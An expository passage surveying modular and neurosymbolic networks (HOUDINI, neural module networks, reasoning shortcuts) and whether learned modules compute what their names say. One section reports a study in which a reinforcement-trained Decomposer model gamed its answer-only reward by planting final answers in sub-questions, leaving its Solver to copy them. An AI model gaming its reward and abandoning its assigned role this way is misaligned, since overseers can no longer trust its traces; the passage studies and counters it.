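| `map e` | applies e to each item separately | doubling gives 6, 2, 8 |
| `fold e z` | starts from z and combines the running result with each item in turn | adding, starting from 0, gives 8 |
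| `conv e` | applies e to each item together with its neighbours | taking the maximum gives 3, 4, 4 |

The combinators also work on graphs, where a node's neighbours are the nodes connected to it. Several familiar network designs are special cases. For example, a `fold` over a neural module is a recurrent network, and a `conv` over a graph is a graph convolutional network. Every program is differentiable, so gradient descent can train all its modules together.

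Each function has a type, which specifies the form of its input and output: a real number, a boolean, an array of a certain shape, a list or a graph. Consider a program that counts the 3s in a list of images:

`counter ∘ map(detector)`

The detector has the type image → bool, so `map(detector)` turns a list of images into a list of booleans, which the counter turns into a number. The reverse order, `detector ∘ map(counter)`, has no consistent type, so the search discards it without training anything.

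As with `is_car`, the type doesn't specify what the output means, and a "bool" in HOUDINI can be any number between 0 and 1. The counter is also a neural module, a recurrent network that learned to count from examples, whereas `count` in NS-VQA is written by hand.

### Search, training and the library

HOUDINI alternates between GENERATE, which proposes programs, and TUNE, which trains them. GENERATE starts with a single hole of the required type, for example list of images → number, and repeatedly fills a hole with a module, a combinator or a composition that may contain further holes. It rejects anything with inconsistent types and tries shorter programs first. Once a program has no holes left, TUNE trains its new modules by gradient descent and measures the program's error on validation data. HOUDINI selects the program with the lowest error.

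Each complete program has to be trained before it can be evaluated, so the search can try only a few. On the last task of one counting sequence, limiting only the number of arguments each function takes left 6,474,938 candidate programs with six components. Adding types reduced this to 175. Chaudhuri still considers scalability the main challenge for this approach, because types rule out impossible programs but don't show which of the remaining ones are good. Later work guides the search more closely. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023) uses a probabilistic model to estimate how well a combination of library modules will perform, and a system called NEAR uses neural relaxations.

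After each task, HOUDINI adds the winning program's modules to the library and freezes them so that later training cannot overwrite them. If the old modules don't help with a new task, the search can always choose an untrained one.

### A shortest path by hand

One of the tasks is to find the cheapest route through a grid of photographs of speed-limit signs. Suppose each square is 2 km across, so that crossing it takes 6 minutes at 20 km/h, 2 minutes at 60 and 1 minute at 120:

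| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A: 60 (2 min) | B: 20 (6 min) | C: 60 (2 min) |
| D: 120 (1 min) | E: 120 (1 min) | F: 120 (1 min) |

A car starts at A, moves horizontally or vertically, and pays for each square when it leaves. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, keeps an estimate d(u) of the cost of reaching each square u. At first this is 0 for the start and infinite for the rest. In every round, the algorithm updates all squares at once:

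new d(u) = min( d(u), min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v)] )

Here w(v) is the cost of leaving v. The estimates develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In round 2, the algorithm reaches C through the slow square B, for a total of 2 + 6 = 8. Two rounds later it finds the detour along the bottom row, which totals only 4 + 1 = 5, and nothing changes after that.

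### The program that HOUDINI found

HOUDINI first learned to read the speed from a single sign. It then learned the path task from grids labelled with the correct costs, and its best program was:

`(conv_g^10 nn_gs1_3) ∘ (map_g (lib.nn_gs1_1 ∘ lib.nn_gs1_2))`

The prefix `lib` marks modules from the library, here the two parts of the sign reader. The program applies this reader to every square and then updates all squares ten times, each time computing a square's new value from the values around it. This is the structure of Bellman-Ford, with the network `nn_gs1_3` in place of the update formula.

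As with the car program, we can draw some firm conclusions from the structure alone. Information travels one square per round, so ten rounds cannot carry it between opposite corners of an eight-by-eight grid, which are 14 steps apart. The program must therefore fail on some grids of that size. The structure of a program can also explain why it failed. A second version of GENERATE, which evolves programs by mutation and crossover, returned a single `map_g` for the same task. This program computes each square's cost from that square's sign alone, so it cannot find paths, and its error was more than four times as large.

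The update network remains a black box. McDermott's renaming test removes no information here, since the name `nn_gs1_3` is already as uninformative as G0034. Valkov and colleagues describe the network as approximating the Bellman-Ford update, but their evidence is the accuracy of the whole program. They did not report testing the network alone, for example by giving it several neighbouring costs and checking whether it returns the smallest total. A network that partly averaged over the two lowest-cost neighbours might also have produced fairly accurate costs.

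Later work shows that it is sometimes possible to prove what such a network computes. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied graph networks that receive edge weights as numbers and have the minimum over neighbours built in. Their loss includes a penalty for every non-zero parameter. They proved that if this loss gets close enough to its minimum on a small set of simple graphs, the network computes the Bellman-Ford result on graphs of any size, with an error proportional to the loss's distance from that minimum. The proof uses the fact that Bellman-Ford needs a certain number of non-zero parameters and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs, so a network near the minimum has no spare parameters to compute anything else. In experiments with two update steps, the average relative error on test graphs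 was 0.006 with a sparsity penalty and 0.288 without one.

Even in this case the intermediate values need interpretation. Training determines the algorithm but not the unit of these values, because the first layer multiplies all costs by some number a and the second layer divides by a. If a is 3, an intermediate value of 12 stands for a distance of 4.

### Benchmarks

Valkov and colleagues tested HOUDINI on sequences of tasks with handwritten digits, photographs of toys and traffic signs. They trained on lists of two to five images and grids of at most four by four, then tested on longer lists of six to eight images and larger grids of five by five. One baseline, low-level transfer, carries over all the weights from the previous task except those of the output layer. Another, progressive networks, keeps the earlier networks and learns connections from them to the new one.

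In the counting sequences, HOUDINI had lower errors than both baselines wherever an earlier task was useful. On adding up digits, both baselines did as poorly as a network trained from scratch, while HOUDINI found a much better program with a `fold`. Valkov and colleagues suspect that its smaller number of parameters helped. They did not compare progressive networks on the path tasks, because these networks are hard to adapt to graphs. The other methods had the following root mean squared errors (RMSE) in path cost:

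| | Signs, after learning to read signs | Digits, after learning to read digits | Signs, after both digit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOUDINI | 1.77 | 1.50 | 3.31 |
| HOUDINI, evolutionary search | 8.32 | 6.67 | 7.88 |
| Low-level transfer | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| Recurrent network with low-level transfer | 5.58 | 5.00 | 6.05 |

The last column is the most relevant to meaning. HOUDINI kept the update network it had trained on grids of digits and learned a new network to read signs. Valkov and colleagues take the result to suggest that the update works regardless of the kind of image. The reused network did work to some extent, but low-level transfer was clearly better on this task.

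### Is reuse evidence of meaning?

Suppose a network learned to detect 3s in one task, and a program for a new task calls the frozen network and works well. It seems likely that the network really does detect 3s, because a network that had learned something else would probably have failed in its new role. How strong this argument is depends on how often a wrong module would pass:

P(right | pass) / P(wrong | pass) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

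If wrong modules pass nearly as often as right ones, the last fraction is close to 1 and reuse tells us almost nothing.

In one sequence of tasks, HOUDINI learned to count a second digit without a label for any individual image of it. When the next task was to recognise that digit, a program made only of frozen modules had an error of 1 percent, the same as newly trained networks. In the same test with toys, the error was 6 percent, against 5 percent for new networks. Nothing in these programs could adapt to the new task, so the modules must have learned to detect the digit and the toy from the counts alone, at least in images like these. Using the wrong module can also produce a visibly larger error. A program that used the frozen digit reader on traffic signs had a path error of 6.9, about twice that of a program with a new reader.

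But other programs show that a reused module can work in a role it was not trained for. HOUDINI's detectors combine a convolutional network that extracts features from the image with a small output network that turns those features into a number. In another sequence, the best program for counting the second digit reused the output network from the detector for the *first* digit. This worked because the program also contained a new feature extractor, which could learn to turn images of the second digit into features the old output network responds to. A reader who named the output network after its original task would misread the program. Reuse is therefore much weaker evidence of a module's role when there is a trainable part between the frozen module and the data.

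A module can also compute the opposite of what its name suggests. Suppose the detector returns 0 for a 3 and 1 for everything else, and the counter subtracts the sum of these values from the length of the list. The count is always right. If the counter is then frozen, any detector trained with it for another digit will also be inverted, so further counting tasks would never reveal the problem. A recognition task would reveal it immediately, because the detector's error would be around 99 percent instead of 1 percent.

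The hardest errors to detect are shortcuts that work in every task. The NS-VQA network that classified shape by colour would have passed any number of reuse tests on images from split A. Training on several tasks is a known remedy for wrong concepts, but it helps only if the shortcut fails in at least one of them.

The search's selection of an old module can also be weak evidence. In the first counting task with a detector in the library, the best program reused the old feature extractor and had an error of 0.38, but a program made entirely of new modules had the same error.

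### When reuse determines a module

Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), in *Modular meta-learning*, tested their algorithm, BounceGrad, on tasks for which the right modules were known. Each task was the sum of two of 16 basic functions, such as the absolute value, the sine and the square. BounceGrad received examples from 230 such tasks but never from a basic function alone. For each task, it had to choose two of its 20 small networks and add their outputs.

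BounceGrad alternates between changing the choice of modules and training them. It proposes a random change to a task's structure and accepts it if the error falls. If the error rises from v to v′, it accepts the change with probability exp((v − v′)/T). The temperature T starts high and falls gradually, so the modules don't settle into roles too early. For a new task, the algorithm only searches for a structure and leaves the modules unchanged.

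The modules recovered all 16 functions, with a visible mismatch in only one, near zero. Thirteen modules matched one function each, two both matched the absolute value, and four were useless. The remaining module served as both the cube root and a scaled arctangent, which are similar on the training range. They differ greatly outside it, so neither name would be reliable for this module. At x = 8, for example, the cube root is 2, while the scaled arctangent never exceeds about 1.2.

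Simple algebra explains why reuse was so informative. If the only task is A + B, the modules could just as well be A + g and B − g for any function g. But if the tasks include A + B, A + C and B + C, and the same three modules serve all of them, then

A = ((A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C)) / 2

and each module is fully determined. HOUDINI's counting tasks lack this property, because detectors only ever feed into counters and a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Freezing also matters. When Alet and colleagues let the modules adjust to each new task, the modules still had roughly the right shapes but no longer the right values.

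Real data has no known functions to compare the learned modules with. On a dataset of a robot pushing objects, tasks with similar objects shared many modules, and the surface made no difference to the sharing, as expected from the physics. The sharing shows which tasks the system treats alike, but not what any module computes.

Theoretical results on shared representations suggest the same conclusion. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proves that sufficiently diverse regression tasks determine a shared representation up to an invertible linear transformation. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions for recovering reusable modules in language models' reasoning, but only up to relabelling, so someone still has to find out which label belongs to which module.

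### Learned libraries since 2025

Running each module separately is the most direct way to find out what it computes. In *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained six recurrent networks on tasks that apply a sequence of shifts to a list of six numbers. The system never received labels for the tasks or shifts. After training, they gave each network lists containing a single 1 and five zeros, and each network moved the 1 by exactly the distance of one of the six true shifts. A separate network had learned which shifts can follow which, and the system could solve new tasks from one example without changing any weights.

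Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, went further and let the system invent its own primitives. A program in their system is a sequence of numbered tokens, which a neural network executes one at a time. After training on shifts of one to five places, token 231 meant "shift by one" and token 476 meant "shift by two". For a shift of eight, which it had never seen, the system used token 231 four times and token 476 twice. Accuracy on such longer shifts was 99 percent, and no other method exceeded 10 percent. The token numbers don't indicate what the tokens mean, so researchers had to work that out from the tokens' behaviour. The printed sequence also slightly simplifies the program that runs, which has a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, although training and search push the weights towards a single token.

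Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, add a network to the library only after proving that it computes its target function on every possible input. The system extracts a logical formula from the trained network, proves that the two agree, and then proves that the formula is equivalent to the target function. This succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on the auxiliary ones. The tasks concern family relations and graphs, for example whether one node can reach another within six steps. The network for that task calls two earlier networks to check whether the second node is within four steps of the first, or within four steps of some node that is at most two steps from the first.

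Two rejected networks show why the proof matters. They were supposed to determine whether a node has exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, and they made no errors on the validation and test data. But their formulas also required the graph to contain a node that is not red, so they fail on graphs where every node is red. In a separate experiment on two simple tasks, a check of only some of the target's properties accepted all ten networks for each task, even though four were wrong for the first task and eight for the second.

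This method needs a complete definition of the target before training starts. Hara and Watanabe could write such a definition for reachability, and someone could write one for the Bellman-Ford update, but nobody has a formula for deciding which images show a 3.

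## Module networks whose parts do not do what their names say

Although nobody has a formula for "dog", people can check a network that should find dogs by marking the dogs in a photograph and comparing their marks with its output. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, made this comparison for neural module networks, in which even steps like counting can be trained networks. The programs were correct and so were about 70 percent of the answers, but many of the modules did not perform the operations they were named for.

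### From a sentence to a tree of modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced module networks for answering questions about images. Most of the modules exchange attention maps, which are grids with one number for each position in the image.

| Module | Input | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| `attend[circle]` | image | a map with high values on circles |
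| `re-attend[above]` | map | the same map, shifted upwards |
| `combine[and]` | two maps | a map of their overlap |
| `classify[color]` | image and map | a probability for each colour |
| `measure[is]` | map | a probability for yes and for no |

A conventional parser first reduces the question to its grammatical skeleton, and simple rules then turn the skeleton into a tree. Words with nothing below them become `attend` modules, words with one or two branches below them become `re-attend` or `combine`, and the top of the tree becomes `measure` for yes-or-no questions and `classify` for all others. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes:

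`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Training adjusts all the modules together to make the correct final answers more probable, without directly training `attend[red]` to look for red. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience". They expected the modules to specialise anyway, because the same `attend[red]` has to work in every question that mentions red. On SHAPES, their dataset of simple coloured shapes, the network answered 90.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.0 percent for always giving the most common answer. They concluded from example outputs that training had divided the work correctly among the modules, but they did not measure how often each module was right.

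On real photographs, the tree was only part of the system. A recurrent network that read the question also predicted an answer, and the system averaged the two predictions. Andreas and colleagues added this network partly because it can guess that a bear is brown when the image is unclear. The modules alone reached 42.7 percent accuracy and the combination 54.8 percent, so someone reading only the tree would have missed much of what produced the answers.

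*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) described the next version, which also learned to choose the layout of the tree. To study the modules without parser errors, Subramanian and colleagues supplied correct programs whenever they measured faithfulness.

### Comparing each module with human labels

Their image task, NLVR2, consists of two photographs and a sentence that is true or false of them. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

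`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and `find` and `filter` give each box a probability. Each module selects the boxes with a probability above 0.5. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected, and a selected box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with one of theirs. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a photograph shows two dogs and `find[dogs]` selects one box on a dog and three on furniture, precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

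The best attainable average was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box. The network with the most flexible `count` module scored 0.11. Its accuracy was 71.2 percent, while LXMERT, the pretrained network it was built on, reached 71.7 percent without any program. Judged by accuracy alone, the readable program would have seemed to have almost no drawback.

The score of 0.11 is partly due to strict scoring. It rose to 0.25 when Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising boxes that overlap a correct box only slightly, and averaging over individual uses of a module instead of whole examples gave 0.39. The most faithful version of the network scored higher on all three measures, with 0.47 on the main one and 0.62 and 0.55 on the other two.

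The text task, DROP, has questions about passages on football games and history. Here a module returns a probability distribution over the words of the passage. People labelled the N phrases that each module should have selected in 215 questions, and the error of a module is

error = −Σᵢ log(probability on phrase i), for i from 1 to N

Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns. If `find[touchdown]` gives each a probability of 0.3, the error (with natural logarithms) is 3.6. If it gives 0.98 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others, the error is 9.2. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so even a perfect module would have an error of 3.3 here. The network trained on questions, answers and some correct programs had an average error of 11.2.

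### How one module ends up doing another's work

The flexible `count` module multiplies the visual features of each box by the probability from the module below, adds up the results and passes the sum through a small neural network. Since the features describe what is in each box, `count` can learn to recognise the dogs itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still correctly returned three. Once the answers are right, training on answers does little to improve `find`.

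The remedy is to give `count` less information. The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities. If the sum is 3.4 and the right answer is 3, the modules that supply the probabilities have to change. But this version counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each add up to one dog. A third design has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes without seeing their contents. Both counters raised faithfulness to 0.28. They could not raise it much further on their own, probably because a correct total doesn't determine which boxes make it up.

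The word vectors cause a different problem, because modern language networks compute each word's vector from the whole sentence. In the program `filter[red](find[car])`, the vector for "car" can also carry the information that the car is red. `find` can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for `filter` to remove. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the photograph, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these were not. Blanking out all the other words before computing the vector for "llamas" fixes this, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, perhaps because some words, like "bat", are ambiguous without their context.

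When a primitive is missing, other modules also have to compensate. To find the longest touchdown, the text network should run `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Without a module for sorting, the program is just `find[touchdown]`, and `find` can give the right answer only by picking out the longest touchdown itself. The name `find` then describes a simpler operation than the one the module has to perform.

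The text network also has a catch-all module, `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage and question. It helps with questions that the other modules can't express, but a program that consists only of `extract-answer` doesn't explain how the network got its answer. The other modules get no training from the questions it handles, and the shared language network learns to do the reasoning internally. Newer systems have similar catch-all queries.

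Subramanian and colleagues also trained some modules on their intended outputs. For images, they first trained `find` and `filter` on another dataset with labelled boxes, using questions such as whether there are any red cars. For text, they used simple heuristics to label the numbers and dates that two of the modules should return. The text modules without such labels also improved, including `filter`, whose error fell from 16.9 to 10.7.

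The table shows how much each remedy improved faithfulness and how it affected task performance. For images, faithfulness is an F1 score (higher is better), and the last column gives accuracy in percent. For text, faithfulness is an error (lower is better), and the last column gives the F1 score of the final answers, from 0 to 100.

| Problem | Remedy | Faithfulness | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
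| Images: `count` sees too much | small counter without visual features | 0.11 → 0.28 | 71.2 → 69.6 |
| Images: context in word vectors | blank out other words | 0.28 → 0.33 | 69.6 → 67.3 |
| Images: no labels for modules | train `find` and `filter` first | 0.28 → 0.36 | 69.6 → 69.6 |
| Images: all of these | all three remedies | 0.11 → 0.47 | 71.2 → 68.7 |
| Text: catch-all module | remove it | 9.5 → 6.9 | 63.5 → 60.8 |
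| Text: no sorting or comparison | add these modules | 8.4 → 6.5 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Text: no labels for modules | supervise numbers and dates | 11.2 → 6.5 | 65.3 → 65.7 |

The network without sorting modules had an error of 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the network with sorting and supervised outputs, and 11.2 for the network with sorting but no such supervision. Having the right primitive is therefore less useful than the sorting row suggests if nothing makes the network use it.

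Scores also varied widely around these averages, depending on the word. `find[dogs]`, which looks for a common object in NLVR2, had an average score of 0.71, while `find[barbell]` scored 0.29 and `find[safety pin]`, which looks for a rare one, scored 0.05. Checking one instance of a module therefore may not show whether the others can be trusted. The `relocate` module, which moves from an object to a part of it such as a dog's tongue, scored lower in the most faithful network (0.21) than in the least faithful one (0.27).

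### Making several questions use the same step

A follow-up by Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found the same collapse in a network that did have sorting modules. For the question of who kicked the longest field goal, the program is:

`project[who kicked](find-max-num(find[field goal]))`

`find` often selected only the longest field goal, which left `find-max-num` with nothing to compare it to. The final answer was right, but the same phrase in "How many field goals were scored?" requires `find` to return all of them.

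Gupta and colleagues paired questions about the same passage whose programs share a step, and added a training term that penalises any difference between the outputs of that step, without labelling any module outputs. They also invented questions for this purpose, such as "What were the field goals?". The invented questions need no answers, because the term only requires `find` to give the same output for the field goals in both questions. On their data, the faithfulness error fell from 46.3 to 13.0 and the F1 score of the answers rose from 70.3 to 73.5. These figures are not comparable with the 2020 ones.

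The pairs have to be varied enough, as a smaller experiment with only three types of question showed:

| Questions paired with an invented one | F1 on counting questions | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| longest, shortest and counting | 58.8 | 25.9 |

If there are only "longest" and counting questions, `find` can satisfy the new term by returning the longest field goal for the invented question too. This no longer works if the invented question must also agree with a question about the shortest field goal. The easiest way to satisfy every pair is then to return all the field goals. Similarly, BounceGrad recovered its basic functions because each one appeared in sums with several others.

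### Do faithful modules generalise better?

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether modules that do their own jobs work better in new programs, and got mixed results. For images, they tested networks on longer programs than those in training, on programs with more `filter` steps, and on programs that combine two modules that never occurred together in training. The least faithful network tended to do best. For text, they trained on questions that involve a maximum or "greater than" and tested on questions that involve a minimum or "less than", with correct programs supplied. Supervising the module outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

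The difference probably comes from the tests. A `find` module that has learned to return only the longest touchdown is useless in a program for finding the shortest, so this shortcut directly lowers the score on the text test. In the image tests, the flexible `count` module was at the top of every program and could still compensate for the modules below it.

Gupta and colleagues found that consistency also improved results on two further text tests with unfamiliar kinds of program. F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on complex arithmetic, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that require filtering events and then taking the largest or smallest. A comparable network without modules scored 44.1 and 59.3, but the test sets were too small to establish that the module network was better.

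The arrangement of the modules also matters. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Systematic Generalization*, using images of five scattered letters and digits and questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The questions covered 36 characters and four spatial relations. In the hardest version, each character on the left-hand side of a question was paired with only one other character during training, and the test used all the other pairs.

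One study compared two ways to connect three modules. In the tree, one module receives the word for the first character, another the word for the second, and a third combines their outputs using the word for the relation. In the chain, each module passes its output to the next. The tree made almost no errors on new pairs of characters, while the chain did barely better than guessing. Two well-known networks without a fixed module layout, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 14 and 35 percent.

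The chain could answer the questions well when its training included every pair. With few pairs, the module for the second character can learn to respond differently depending on the first character, since it receives the first module's output. The tree prevents this because its second module never receives anything about the first character. This conclusion follows from the control flow alone, as with the ten rounds of HOUDINI's path program. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree so that two modules could locate the characters and one could compare their positions, but good answers on new pairs don't prove that the modules learned these functions.

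Bahdanau and colleagues then tried to have the network learn the layout. When it started with a 10 percent probability of using the tree, it almost never learned to use it in the hardest version, and its error rate was 32 or 48 percent, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90 percent, it kept the tree. When they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to, the average error rate fell from 27 percent with one partner per character to 3 percent with two and 0.2 percent with eighteen. More varied data thus removed most of the problem, consistent with the results on paired questions. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) also cites earlier findings that modules become coupled and fail to specialise without strong regularisers.

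### Can people spot failures from the modules?

The papers on the CLEVR systems described earlier did not test whether a trace helps people predict what a system will do. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested this for a module network. Earlier module networks had needed correct layouts during training. Without them, one network's accuracy on CLEVR dropped from 83.7 to 69.0 percent, and another network failed to train at all. The stack network avoids this problem by running every module at each step and averaging the results with learned weights. The modules store their attention maps on a stack for later steps to retrieve. After training on answers alone, the network put over 98 percent of the weight on a single module on average. The printed list of modules is therefore close to what runs, but not identical, since keeping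 only the top module at each step lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 90.0 percent.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the module chosen at each step, the words it attended to and its attention map. They also saw examples from MAC, which produces similar maps but has no named modules. In one task, they rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they judged whether the network had answered correctly, without seeing its answer. Each network had failed on half of its 200 examples, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

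| Network | Clarity | Failures and successes identified | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, trained with correct layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack network, trained on answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The ± values are 95 percent confidence intervals. People predicted failures measurably better than chance only for the stack network trained on answers alone, not for the network they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this second network learned to print the layouts from its training data while solving the problem in some other way. That would fit a later finding by Subramanian and colleagues, in which correct programs ran on unfaithful modules.

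But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Even if people could read both stack networks equally well, a gap of 8 points between them would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the better one's lead over MAC is smaller. The experiment gives good evidence that named modules make people feel they understand a network, but little evidence that the modules improve people's predictions.

### Modules made of language models

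Benchmarks still rarely score intermediate steps, according to *Explain Before You Answer* (2025), a survey of visual reasoning. The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 study is *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026), on systems in which each module is a language model with written instructions. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker trained two such systems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.

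In one system, a Decomposer reads a question and supporting passages and splits the question into simpler sub-questions for a separate Solver to answer. During training, accuracy rose by 31 points to 55 percent, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the final answer rose from 14 to 60 percent. The Decomposer was solving the problem itself, and the Solver was copying its answer. Cao and colleagues deliberately paired a 7-billion-parameter Decomposer with a 0.5-billion-parameter Solver, partly because this imbalance increases the pressure on the Decomposer to put answers in the sub-questions.

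In the other system, a Reader is supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage retrieved by a search. The test changed the passage to support the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the new passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada. The Reader followed the altered passage 86 percent of the time before training, but less than 60 percent afterwards. Ignoring the passage would give about 51 percent. The Reader had learned to rely on its memory, which was often more dependable than the search.

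To counter this, Cao and colleagues measure what the role instructions contribute to the probability of each possible next word v:

u(v) = log p(v | role instructions) − log p(v | neutral instructions)

A training penalty then keeps u close to its values before reinforcement learning, while allowing a shift that is equal for all words. The module may still improve at the task, but the role instructions should keep influencing it in the same way. This works only if the instructions already produced the intended behaviour. With the penalty, the Reader followed the altered passage 87 percent of the time and lost about 7 points of accuracy. The Decomposer's rate of planted answers stayed at 14 percent, but its accuracy was only 30 percent, and it lost 86 percent of the original gain from training.

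Cao and colleagues take the 86 percent as a measure of how much of the improvement depended on violating the role. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the penalty can also block legitimate learning. Under the strongest penalty they tried, planted answers were even rarer, yet accuracy recovered to 35 percent.

A correct module output is also of little use as an explanation if later steps ignore it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this by correcting or altering a language model's intermediate result, such as the scores in a grading rubric, and checking whether the final decision changes accordingly. For models that draw intermediate images, *See2Think* (2026) separately scores whether the drawing correctly carries out the requested operation and whether the later reasoning uses what the drawing contains.

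When ordinary code does the later steps, it has much less scope to compensate for a wrong input. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), language models were shown a diagram of a graph and wrote a program that listed its connections and computed the answer from them. Of the 405 correct programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, at most 6 contained a wrong list. Among its incorrect programs whose lists could be checked, 37 had only a wrong list, 3 had only a wrong algorithm, and 10 had both. But a right answer is better evidence of a right reading on some tasks than on others, because a misread graph can have the same answer as the true one.

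## Driving rules and digit sums: correct answers from misidentified concepts

In the module networks described above, trained modules could compensate for each other's errors. A designer can prevent this by replacing everything except the perception network with correct, hand-written rules. But the perception network may still learn the wrong concepts if the rules turn those concepts into the right answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

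Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, use the example of a car that decides from a dashcam image whether to stop:

`stop = red_light(image) or pedestrian(image)`

The rule is correct. A neural network supplies the two concepts, and it learns from images labelled only with the right action. Suppose it learns to return true for `red_light` whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never returns true for `pedestrian`. Under the normal rule, the car still does everything right:

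| Image contains | Concepts the network returns | Normal rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | go | go |
| a red light | `red_light` | stop | go |
| a pedestrian | `red_light` | stop | go (wrong) |
| both | `red_light` | stop | go (wrong) |

The last column shows the results of installing the same network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The ambulance drives on when a pedestrian is on the road. The traces were wrong even before the network was installed there, because they recorded a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

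More training of the same kind would not help. In DeepProbLog, a well-known language for such systems, the network returns a probability for each concept, and the system adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that lead to a given action. For the normal rule this gives

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p_red)(1 − p_ped)

If p_red is 0.9 and p_ped is 0.2, the probability of stopping is 0.92. The formula treats the two concepts identically. If both are 0.5 for an image of a pedestrian, P(stop) is 0.75, and raising either one to 0.6 increases it to 0.8, so the label "stop" does not favour the right concept.

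Marconato and colleagues point out that the shortcut is harmless to anyone who only needs correct actions under the original rule. It matters to people who read the traces or want to use the network with other rules.

### Counting the shortcuts

Formally, a concept extractor f maps each image to concepts, and an inference layer β maps the concepts to an answer. Let g be the true concepts of an image. A concept remapping α then describes how f misreads them: α(g) is the combination of concepts that f returns for images whose true concepts are g. In the driving example, α maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only". A remapping keeps all the answers right if

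β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended reading, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition. Every other remapping that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. A remapping can also be probabilistic, with f returning different concepts for different images of the same g, but deterministic ones are easiest to count.

Suppose the training data contain every combination of concepts and f can learn any remapping. If M combinations lead to the same answer, each of them can map to any of the M, so there are M^M ways to remap them. In the driving example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 remappings keep every answer correct, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

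Checking larger tasks for shortcuts requires software. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides countrss, a tool that turns the condition into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. A designer can run it before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between red lights and pedestrians, and its method can certify that a task has no shortcuts.

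### Small cases by hand

Using one network to read each object in the input separately leaves far fewer shortcuts, because the network has to misread an object the same way wherever it occurs. Suppose each input consists of two images of handwritten bits, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the right answer, since swapping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. A network that reads every image as the same bit fails whenever the bits differ, so the swap is the only shortcut. If the network reads both images together, there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts.

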